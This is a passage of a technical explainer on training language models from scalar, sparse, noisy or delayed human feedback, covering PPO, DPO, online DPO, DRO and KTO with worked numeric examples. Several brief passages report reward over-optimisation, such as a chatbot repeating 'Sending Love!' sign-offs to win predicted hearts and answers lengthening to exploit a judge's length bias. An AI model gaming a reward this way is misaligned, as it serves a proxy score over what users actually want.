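# Training language models on human feedback that is scalar, sparse, noisy or late

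## What human feedback on text consists of

Training on human feedback adjusts a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, so that it writes more of what people judge good. It follows a longer first stage in which the model learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. That text contains errors, abuse and prejudice. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) lists toxic, inaccurate and unhelpful output among the results of training on prediction alone, and adds that automatic quality scores often miss these faults. So developers ask people for their judgment, or watch what people do.

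A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives one bit of information about a response that may be several hundred words long. This feedback is sparse because most users never click, and noisy because some click for reasons that have little to do with the answer. It can also come late, since some users discover only a week later that the answer was wrong. Training methods differ mainly in which of these problems they can handle.

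*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces training on human feedback to experiments in which a person watched a learning agent and rewarded it directly, as in TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009). In 2011 two groups independently replaced the rewards with comparisons between behaviours, and researchers later applied such comparisons to games and robots. Work on text followed, with Kreutzer and colleagues training a translation system on ratings of one to five stars in 2018, and Jaques and colleagues training a dialogue system in 2019 on preferences that people showed implicitly while chatting. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied human comparisons to a large pretrained model, GPT-2, in a formulation that later work still uses.

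### The probability of a response

A user might ask an assistant for a short email to Dana moving Thursday's meeting to Friday. When the assistant returns a draft, the user may rate it thumbs up or thumbs down, ignore it, or reply.

The model wrote that draft in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigned a probability to every possible next token, given the request and the text so far, and drew one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it drew gives the probability of the whole draft. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response,

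$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the usual name for the model under training when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. If "Hi" had probability 0.5, "Dana" 0.9 and the comma 0.8, the greeting had probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. A draft of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of only about two in ten billion. Because these products become so small, the mathematics uses logarithms, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

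Training raises the probability of a response by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the response's tokens become more likely in that context. The token probabilities multiply, so raising each of the 100 tokens from 0.8 to 0.82 makes the draft almost twelve times as probable. Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, the other responses together lose as much probability as this draft gains. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so feedback on Dana's email also changes what it writes to other people. That is the purpose of training, but it also means that bad feedback on one email can make other responses worse.

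### Reward, minus a price for drifting

A training method assigns each response a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and tries to raise its average. Left alone, that goal invites trouble, since a model can find odd text that scores well. Most methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before feedback training, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

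$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, and the whole term is called the KL penalty.

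Suppose the assistant can write only two drafts to Dana, one long and one short. The reference policy writes the long one 60% of the time and the short one 40%. The short draft earns a reward of 1, the long one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Policy | Share of short drafts | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Best balance | 64% | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
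| Always short | 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At the best balance, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the short draft has a probability of more than 99.9%.

Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty keeps some variety in the output and holds the policy near the kind of text on which their reward was valid. In their experiments on style, it also helped define the task, because they asked people to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many developers who train reasoning models with rewards that a program can verify have switched the penalty off. They presumably have less reason to stay close to the reference policy when a checker remains reliable on unfamiliar text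 than when the reward is an estimate of human taste.

### How a judgment becomes a change in the weights

The plainest way to pursue this goal is the policy gradient. Writing $R$ for the reward after the KL penalty and $\theta$ for the weights, the direction of change is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

After the model writes a response and receives a score for it, the training algorithm subtracts the score expected for that prompt. It then adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference, making the response more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. In this plain form of the method, the same difference multiplies every token's contribution to the update, so a good greeting and a wrong date in one response receive the same credit or blame.

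The expected score $b(x)$ is the baseline. Suppose the two drafts are now equally likely and users rate them out of ten, giving the short one 10 and the long one 8. Without a baseline, every long draft the model writes makes long drafts more probable, because 8 is positive. Training still favors short drafts on average, because a score of 10 produces a larger step than a score of 8. The two possible steps in the log-odds of writing the short draft are +5 and −4, which average +0.5. With a baseline of 9, both steps are +0.5, so the average is the same and the noise is gone. Lambert gives the general result that subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and says that a simple average of recent rewards is often enough to steady the gradient.

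### One record of feedback

A single piece of feedback consists of the prompt, the response, the judgment and the time the judgment arrived. *Bridging the Gap* defines feedback as a function of an input and one or more outputs, which covers everything except the time. The time matters because the model may have changed since it produced the response.

The judgment itself can take several forms, each of which the email could attract:

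- A choice between two. The assistant shows a long draft and a short one, and the user picks the short one.
- A rating. The user gives the draft four stars out of five.
- A click. The user presses thumbs down, or a heart.
- An edit. The user deletes the second paragraph and sends the rest.
- A written reply. The user answers, "Shorter, please."

Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons over scores after finding that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers. They asked people to pick the best of four texts at a time, so that one reading of the prompt served for several comparisons. An edit provides more information than a comparison. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) get three kinds of training data from one edit: a corrected text to imitate, a preference pair in which the edited version beats the original, and a penalty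 that grows with the amount of editing and is zero if the user leaves the draft alone.

Written replies are the most varied form of feedback. Some state the fault directly, such as "I said YES or NO only" in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts written replies into five types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without a correction, asking for clarification, and praise.

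*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a step that translates feedback into a reward by determining what the feedback is about and what number to assign it. This step is trivial for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A comment such as "Shorter, please" requires a model of some kind, perhaps a classifier that converts the comment to −1, 0 or +1 and loses the request for a shorter response.

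### Five questions to ask of any feedback

The email shows the properties of feedback that a training method has to account for: its form, its reliability, how often people give it, how often it is positive, and when it arrives.

The form of the feedback limits what anyone can learn from it. A thumbs down on a draft message doesn't show whether the problem was the length, the tone or the day it mentioned. A choice between two drafts shows which one the person preferred, but not whether either was good.

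Feedback is unreliable, or noisy, when the recorded judgment differs from the judgment it is taken to represent. Politeness is one source of noise. A user who writes "Thanks for trying, I'll do it myself" has rejected the draft in friendly words. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small model to interpret such reactions, and its first version classified warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise with more than 90% confidence. Even a correctly interpreted reaction can mislead. In a customer-service simulation where customers could not see whether the assistant had completed their task, 80% of the attempts that a later version accepted as good were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Because the users were simulated, this figure shows that the problem can occur but is little evidence of how often it occurs with real people.

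A sincere judgment can also apply only to the user who gave it, such as a preference for ending every email with "Cheers". Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter critical replies from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

How often people give feedback depends largely on whether they are asked. Paid annotators judge every response they are shown, but users choose whether to give feedback. Metz and colleagues point out that users therefore tend to give an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down to very good or very bad responses. Voluntary feedback can also be rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

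Training on human feedback also requires deciding how to interpret silence, because a user who copies the draft and closes the window leaves the same record as one who gives up on it. Metz and colleagues allow that silence can count as agreement, Han and colleagues label every message without a heart as 0, and Kongsilp has the model learn nothing from silence. These assumptions are incompatible, and the choice between them can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

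How often feedback is positive is separate from how often users give it. Users might judge every draft and dislike nearly all of them. The interface also affects how much feedback is positive. If users can only press a heart, the rate of judging equals the rate of approval. By contrast, four of the five kinds of written reply in the scheme of Don-Yehiya and colleagues are negative.

Feedback on even a single email arrives at very different times. The click comes within seconds and "Shorter, please" within a minute or so, but the news that Dana turned up on Thursday comes days later. Han and colleagues mention the user's return the next day as a possible signal, but warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, are much harder to predict from a response.

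### Words that are easily confused

Feedback can be sparse in three senses, each calling for a different remedy. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 drafts of 100 tokens each, and users judge 50 of them, 5 favourably. Few drafts are judged, few judgments are favourable, and each judgment is a single number for a whole draft. Paying annotators to judge every draft would supply the missing judgments, but it would not raise the proportion that are favourable. Asking them to judge every sentence helps with credit assignment, which means working out which words earned the verdict, but takes far more of their time.

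Delayed feedback and asynchronous feedback also differ. Delay is the time between showing a response and receiving the judgment on it. Feedback is asynchronous when it arrives on no fixed schedule while serving and training continue, so that, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, the agent does not have to stop and wait for the human. If a team halts training for a week until its annotators finish, the feedback is delayed but not asynchronous. Feedback can also be asynchronous with hardly any delay, as when a user clicks immediately on a product whose developers update the model every night regardless. Ziegler and colleagues used a partly asynchronous setup in which labelers judged new samples while training ran, but training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Without such pauses, the judged responses often come from an older version of the model, which complicates the update.

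The last confusion is between human feedback and the score of a reward model, a separate network that developers train to predict human judgments, often by fitting it to comparisons. The model can instantly score any text, including text that no person has read, but the score is still a prediction. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the hearts predicted by Han and colleagues' model had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. Nobody had trained those versions to collect hearts. When training optimized heavily for predicted hearts, the chatbot began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

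A general-purpose language model acting as judge is no safer a substitute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had a strong model revise them, both with and without a complaint from a simulated user. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, an even stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time, little better than chance. On real conversations the figure was 34%, but there the check for which revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators, so the result with planted errors deserves more weight.

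## Choosing between two answers

Comparing two drafts is easier than scoring one, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that relative judgments contain less information than absolute ones. If the user picks the short draft of the email to Dana, the record is a preference pair, with the short draft as the chosen response and the long one as the rejected. Training on such pairs requires a rule that connects choices to rewards.

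### From choices to rewards

Most preference training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%.

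Nobody observes the rewards, so a reward model has to estimate them from the choices. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. For each pair, with $y_w$ as the chosen response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made.

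| Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted chance. A pair that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore changes the model far more than a pair it ranks correctly. The correction shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

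The loss uses only the direction of the preference. Lambert describes labeling interfaces with five- or eight-point scales, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, and notes that Anthropic's early work collected eight-point answers and then reduced them to a binary choice. After that reduction, a slight preference for the short draft is recorded the same way as a strong one.

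### Raising the predicted reward

The trained reward model then scores responses in place of the person. The classic way to optimise against it is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a refinement of the policy gradient. PPO scores each response with the reward model and subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected score from each point in the text, and this prediction is the baseline. The advantage, $A_t$, is the score minus this prediction.

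PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.5. Once its probability passes 0.6, raising it further does not increase the objective. This limit lets the algorithm reuse a batch for several updates, even though the policy has changed slightly since it generated the responses.

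### The experiments that established the method

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied this procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and optimised a policy with PPO. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for a 6.7-billion-parameter version by roughly five points, to about 65%.

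In the same study, the researchers trained a range of policies against an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked labelers to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests, producing models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. The PPO stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model overfitted when the team shuffled these pairs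 together as separate examples, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so that figure combines the effects of the example answers and the comparisons. Labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on the example answers, which is the better estimate of what the comparisons and PPO added. The PPO stage also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, but mixing pretraining text into the updates recovered much of the loss.

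### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. The policy must also keep generating new text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pursue the same objective using only the policy, the reference policy and a fixed set of pairs. The derivation of this method, DPO, has four steps.

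**The best policy.** The previous section described in words the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. In symbols, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the normalising term. To see why this policy is the best, substitute it into the objective, which for a single prompt becomes

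$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The $Z(x)$ term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In the earlier example of a short and a long draft, where $\beta$ was 1, $\log Z$ is 0.52, which matches the best total in the table.

**The reward, solved from the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

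$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

At the best balance, the policy writes the short draft 64% of the time, up from 40%, and the long one 36% of the time, down from 60%. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.48 for the short draft and −0.52 for the long one. Adding 0.52 to each recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

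With only two possible drafts, $Z(x)$ is easy to calculate, but for a real language model it is a sum over every text the model could write, which would take far too much computation. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and both drafts answer the same prompt, its term is the same in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, 0.48 − (−0.52) = 1 gives the correct difference without using $Z(x)$.

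**The loss.** The last step puts the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$. Write $g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for a response's log-ratio, which shows how far training has raised its log-probability. Inserting the difference into the reward-model loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

This is possible because there is a second answer. If the only feedback were a thumbs-up on the short draft, $\beta\log Z(x)$ would remain in the equation, so a method for single ratings has to replace that term with something else.

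Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\beta$ times the value in the last column of the table above. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

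Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can also improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely. This happens if, for example, the chosen answer's probability falls from 2% to 1% and the rejected one's falls from 2% to 0.2%. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) argue that this can make a model unlearn good answers, and they add a term to the loss to help keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

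### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Both the reward model and DPO depend on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes strong assumptions about how people choose.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone shares one reward scale. Suppose 60% of users prefer the short draft by 2 points and the other 40% prefer the long draft by 2 points. The short draft then wins about 58% of comparisons, and the model fits a difference of 0.31 points, which is nearly a tie even though every user has a clear preference.

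It also assumes that the choice depends only on the difference in reward, so differences must add up. If people choose the short draft over a medium one 73% of the time, and the medium one over the long one 73% of the time, they must choose the short one over the long one 88% of the time. If they choose it only 75% of the time, no set of rewards can fit all three results.

Unanimous choices cause a related problem. Suppose two drafts are identical except that one misspells Dana's name. If 99% of users choose the correct one, the fitted difference is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. If everyone chooses it, no finite difference is large enough. A one-letter mistake then outweighs a difference in tone that divides users 88 to 12, because the model treats agreement between judges as strength of preference. Azar and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Afanasyev and Iov, showed that when preferences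 are this certain, DPO's implied reward goes to infinity and the KL penalty stops restraining the policy. The problem also affects pairs without obvious mistakes, because every pair looks unanimous in a dataset with one judgment per pair.

Preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A group can break this rule even when each member follows it. Suppose three users compare a short draft, a detailed one and a warm one. Their rankings, best first, are:

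- short, detailed, warm
- detailed, warm, short
- warm, short, detailed

Two out of three people prefer the short draft to the detailed one, two out of three prefer the detailed draft to the warm one, and two out of three prefer the warm draft to the short one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three drafts the same reward, so it predicts that each draft has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. Rafailov and colleagues mention an alternative goal, the von Neumann winner, from research on preference learning without absolute rewards. It is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. In this example, that policy writes each draft a third of the time.

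### Better does not mean good

The last assumption is that both answers are worth comparing. The better answer has a predicted 73% chance of winning whether the rewards are 9 and 8 or −8 and −9. However many times the same two answers are compared, the choices can't show whether both are excellent or both are useless.

The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The arbitrary zero does not affect choices among answers to one prompt. It matters when a developer compares the score with a fixed threshold, for instance to decide whether the assistant should show its draft or ask the user a question first. It also matters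 when comparing answers to different prompts, because rewards of 3 for a legal answer and 1 for Dana's email do not show that the legal answer is better.

Suppose both drafts move the meeting to Wednesday instead of Friday, and the user picks the shorter one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and that models can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. This pair can still teach the assistant to be brief, but not to write "Friday", because neither draft contains that word.

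Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state this limit as a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They show that if a good response never appears in the comparisons for a prompt, DPO leaves its probability unchanged. The theorem assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. In a real network all responses share the same weights, so the probability of "Friday" will change, but this pair gives no reason to expect it to rise. The model would have to learn to prefer the right day from other pairs, in which the right day beats the wrong one.

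### Old pairs and fresh pairs

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that developers collect the pairs once and train on them without generating new ones. As the policy improves, more of those pairs contain text it would no longer generate. In online training, the policy generates new pairs throughout training, which are then judged. The theoretical argument for this is that new pairs can cover responses missing from an offline dataset. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the range of responses in an offline dataset limits how efficiently training can use it, and argues for collecting new comparisons from the current policy.

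*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of DPO at Meta on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Offline DPO used answers that the starting model had written before training. Online DPO used answers from the latest version of the model at every step, and semi-online DPO switched to the latest version only every few steps. The paper also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that uses the average score of several answers to one prompt as the baseline.

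| Training | Answers come from | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | the starting model | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | a copy refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | the current model | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | the current model | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO also started with the model's own answers, so the gap comes mainly from refreshing them during training. On mathematics, generating answers with a copy of the model updated only every 100 steps worked as well as fully online training, although the researchers found that interval too unstable for general instructions.

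A program checked the mathematical answers and a reward model ranked the others, so no person judged any of these pairs. AlpacaEval also uses a language model to judge answers, and the researchers observed that answers grew longer as training exploited the reward model's bias toward length. However, AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for length, and online DPO also led under a second judge model, by 62.8% to 39.4%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fresh answers help when the judge is automatic and instantly available. People cannot supply judgments that quickly. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers human comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks.

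Whether a model improves more from its own new answers or from existing ones can depend on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on existing pairs of answers from a public dataset or on pairs the model had just written. The same automatic judge labelled both kinds. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from the existing pairs. Zephyr, which had received only supervised training, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from the existing ones. Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three, lost 1.6 points when trained on its own answers and gained 0.2 from the existing pairs.

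The order of training mattered too. After Zephyr had trained on the existing pairs, a second round on its own answers added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on the existing pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality answers close to its own. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a weak model rarely writes an answer worth choosing. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that what the model produces still limits online preference training.

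The experiments of Pan and colleagues support that explanation. DPO's results improved consistently when they improved the chosen answers and held the rejected ones fixed, but barely changed when they varied the quality of the rejected answers and held the chosen ones fixed. Pan and colleagues also show that online DPO essentially reduces to imitating the chosen answers if those stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. Fresh pairs should therefore help most when the policy, given several attempts, can produce a better answer than the dataset contains.

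Online training may also need fewer judgments. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model and a policy continually as choices arrived (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*). With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched offline training on 200,000. Their method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to explore, so the tenfold reduction in labels is not due to continual updating alone. They extrapolate that the reduction would be a thousandfold at one million labels.

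### What laboratories report using

Published recipes mix these methods. According to Lambert, whose account runs to late November 2026, the makers of the open model Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs in 2024 and included answers from the model they were training. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, instead took the chosen answers from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much weaker model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. The reasoning is that the contrast between the answers matters more than which model wrote them. Pan and colleagues would attribute the benefit mostly to the quality of the chosen answers. The recipe supplies both a wide contrast and strong chosen answers, so its success cannot show which explanation is right.

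In most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training, another language model now makes the comparisons. Lambert writes that the developers of the leading models have not released full details of their training or said how much of the preference data comes from people and how much from AI.

Several newer recipes rely less on preference pairs. The developers of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra train separate specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match the specialists on text that the final model writes. Lambert concludes that, for learning from preferences, DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. Developers still use them widely because they are simple to run and the choice of data often matters more than the algorithm. Lambert expects the gap to persist, since laboratories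 that have already built reinforcement-learning systems for reasoning can also use them for preferences.

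## Rating one answer at a time

Most people who use an assistant see one answer and judge it alone, if they judge it at all. The record consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a number $r$, which could be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, a star rating, or a reward computed from whether a programmer accepted a suggested line of code. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that such records are far more plentiful than preference pairs, because users produce them while pairs mostly come from paid raters. They add that comparing answers gets harder as models improve, since the rater has to choose between two strong ones.

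A rating can also show whether an answer was good, which a comparison cannot. But to use the rating, a training method needs an estimate of how good answers to that prompt normally are.

### The missing baseline

The derivation of DPO expressed the reward in terms of the best policy and the normalising term $Z(x)$. Moving that term to the other side gives

$$r(x,y)-V^*(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

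The best policy produces a response more often than the reference policy does if the response's reward is above $V^*(x)$, and less often if it is below. $V^*(x)$ cancels in DPO, which compares two responses to the same prompt, but it does not cancel when there is only one response.

An answer that scores 0.6 is poor if the prompt is the email to Dana, where answers average 0.9, but good if the prompt is an obscure tax question, where they average 0.3. Training should make the poor answer less likely and the good one more likely. If the method uses a baseline of 0.6 for all prompts, the difference is zero in both cases and the model learns nothing from either answer. The method also reinforces every ordinary email, at 0.9, and discourages every ordinary tax answer, at 0.3, although neither is better or worse than usual for its prompt.

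The bar is close to the average score only when the KL penalty is heavy. In the earlier example of a short and a long draft, the reference policy's average reward is 0.40. With $\beta$ at 5 the bar is 0.42, at 1 it is 0.52, and at 0.1 it is 0.91. A lightly penalised policy can concentrate on the best answers, so an answer has to be nearly the best to gain probability.

A developer could in principle estimate the bar by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over many answers sampled from the reference policy, but the estimate would be extremely noisy because rare answers with high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

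### Learning what score to expect

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the bar. The policy $\pi$ and the value network $V$ together minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $\mu$ is whatever policy wrote the logged responses. The loss is the squared gap between the two sides of the equation for the best policy.

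The best policy and its value function make the loss zero, which is the minimum because the loss is a sum of squares. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other pair minimises it if $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give nonzero probability to the same responses for each prompt. Any pair with zero loss must satisfy the equation for each of those responses. The policy's probabilities must also sum to one, which happens only if $V=V^*$. The two networks can therefore train together without a separate step to enforce the relation between them.

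Real logs fall well short of the condition. Many contain only one response per prompt, which also allows a useless solution with zero loss, in which the policy does not change and the value network memorises each response's score. DRO can learn from such a log only if the value network predicts scores from similar prompts instead of memorising them. The published experiments do not isolate this case, because their data could include several responses to the same prompt.

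The term $V(x)$ resembles the baseline of the policy gradient. When the current policy wrote the responses, a baseline only reduces noise, but on logged data it also changes the average direction of the update. Suppose the policy now writes short and long drafts equally often, but an older model wrote the log, and 80% of its drafts are long. Users rated every draft 8 out of 10, so there is no reason to change the policy. Without a baseline, each short draft moves the log-odds of writing a short draft by +4, and each long draft moves them by −4. These steps would cancel if the log had equal numbers of each, but here they average −2.4, and the policy drifts toward long drafts only because the log contains more of them. Subtracting $V(x) = 8$ from each rating makes every step zero.

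Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong value. For a policy trained against a fixed $V$, the error in any response's log-probability is at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\max_{y}\left|\big(V^{\pi}(x)-V(x)\big)\left(1-\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\right|,$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the value that fits the trained policy best. The bound shrinks to zero if the value is right, or if the policy matches the one that wrote the log. A small $\beta$ magnifies any mistake. The formula also shows when one constant is enough for all prompts, which is when they all have the same value.

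### A reference point for the whole batch

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, does not predict scores at all. It takes a label for each response, desirable or undesirable. With $g_\theta(y)$ again standing for a response's log-ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[g_\theta(y)-z_0]\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-g_\theta(y)]\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

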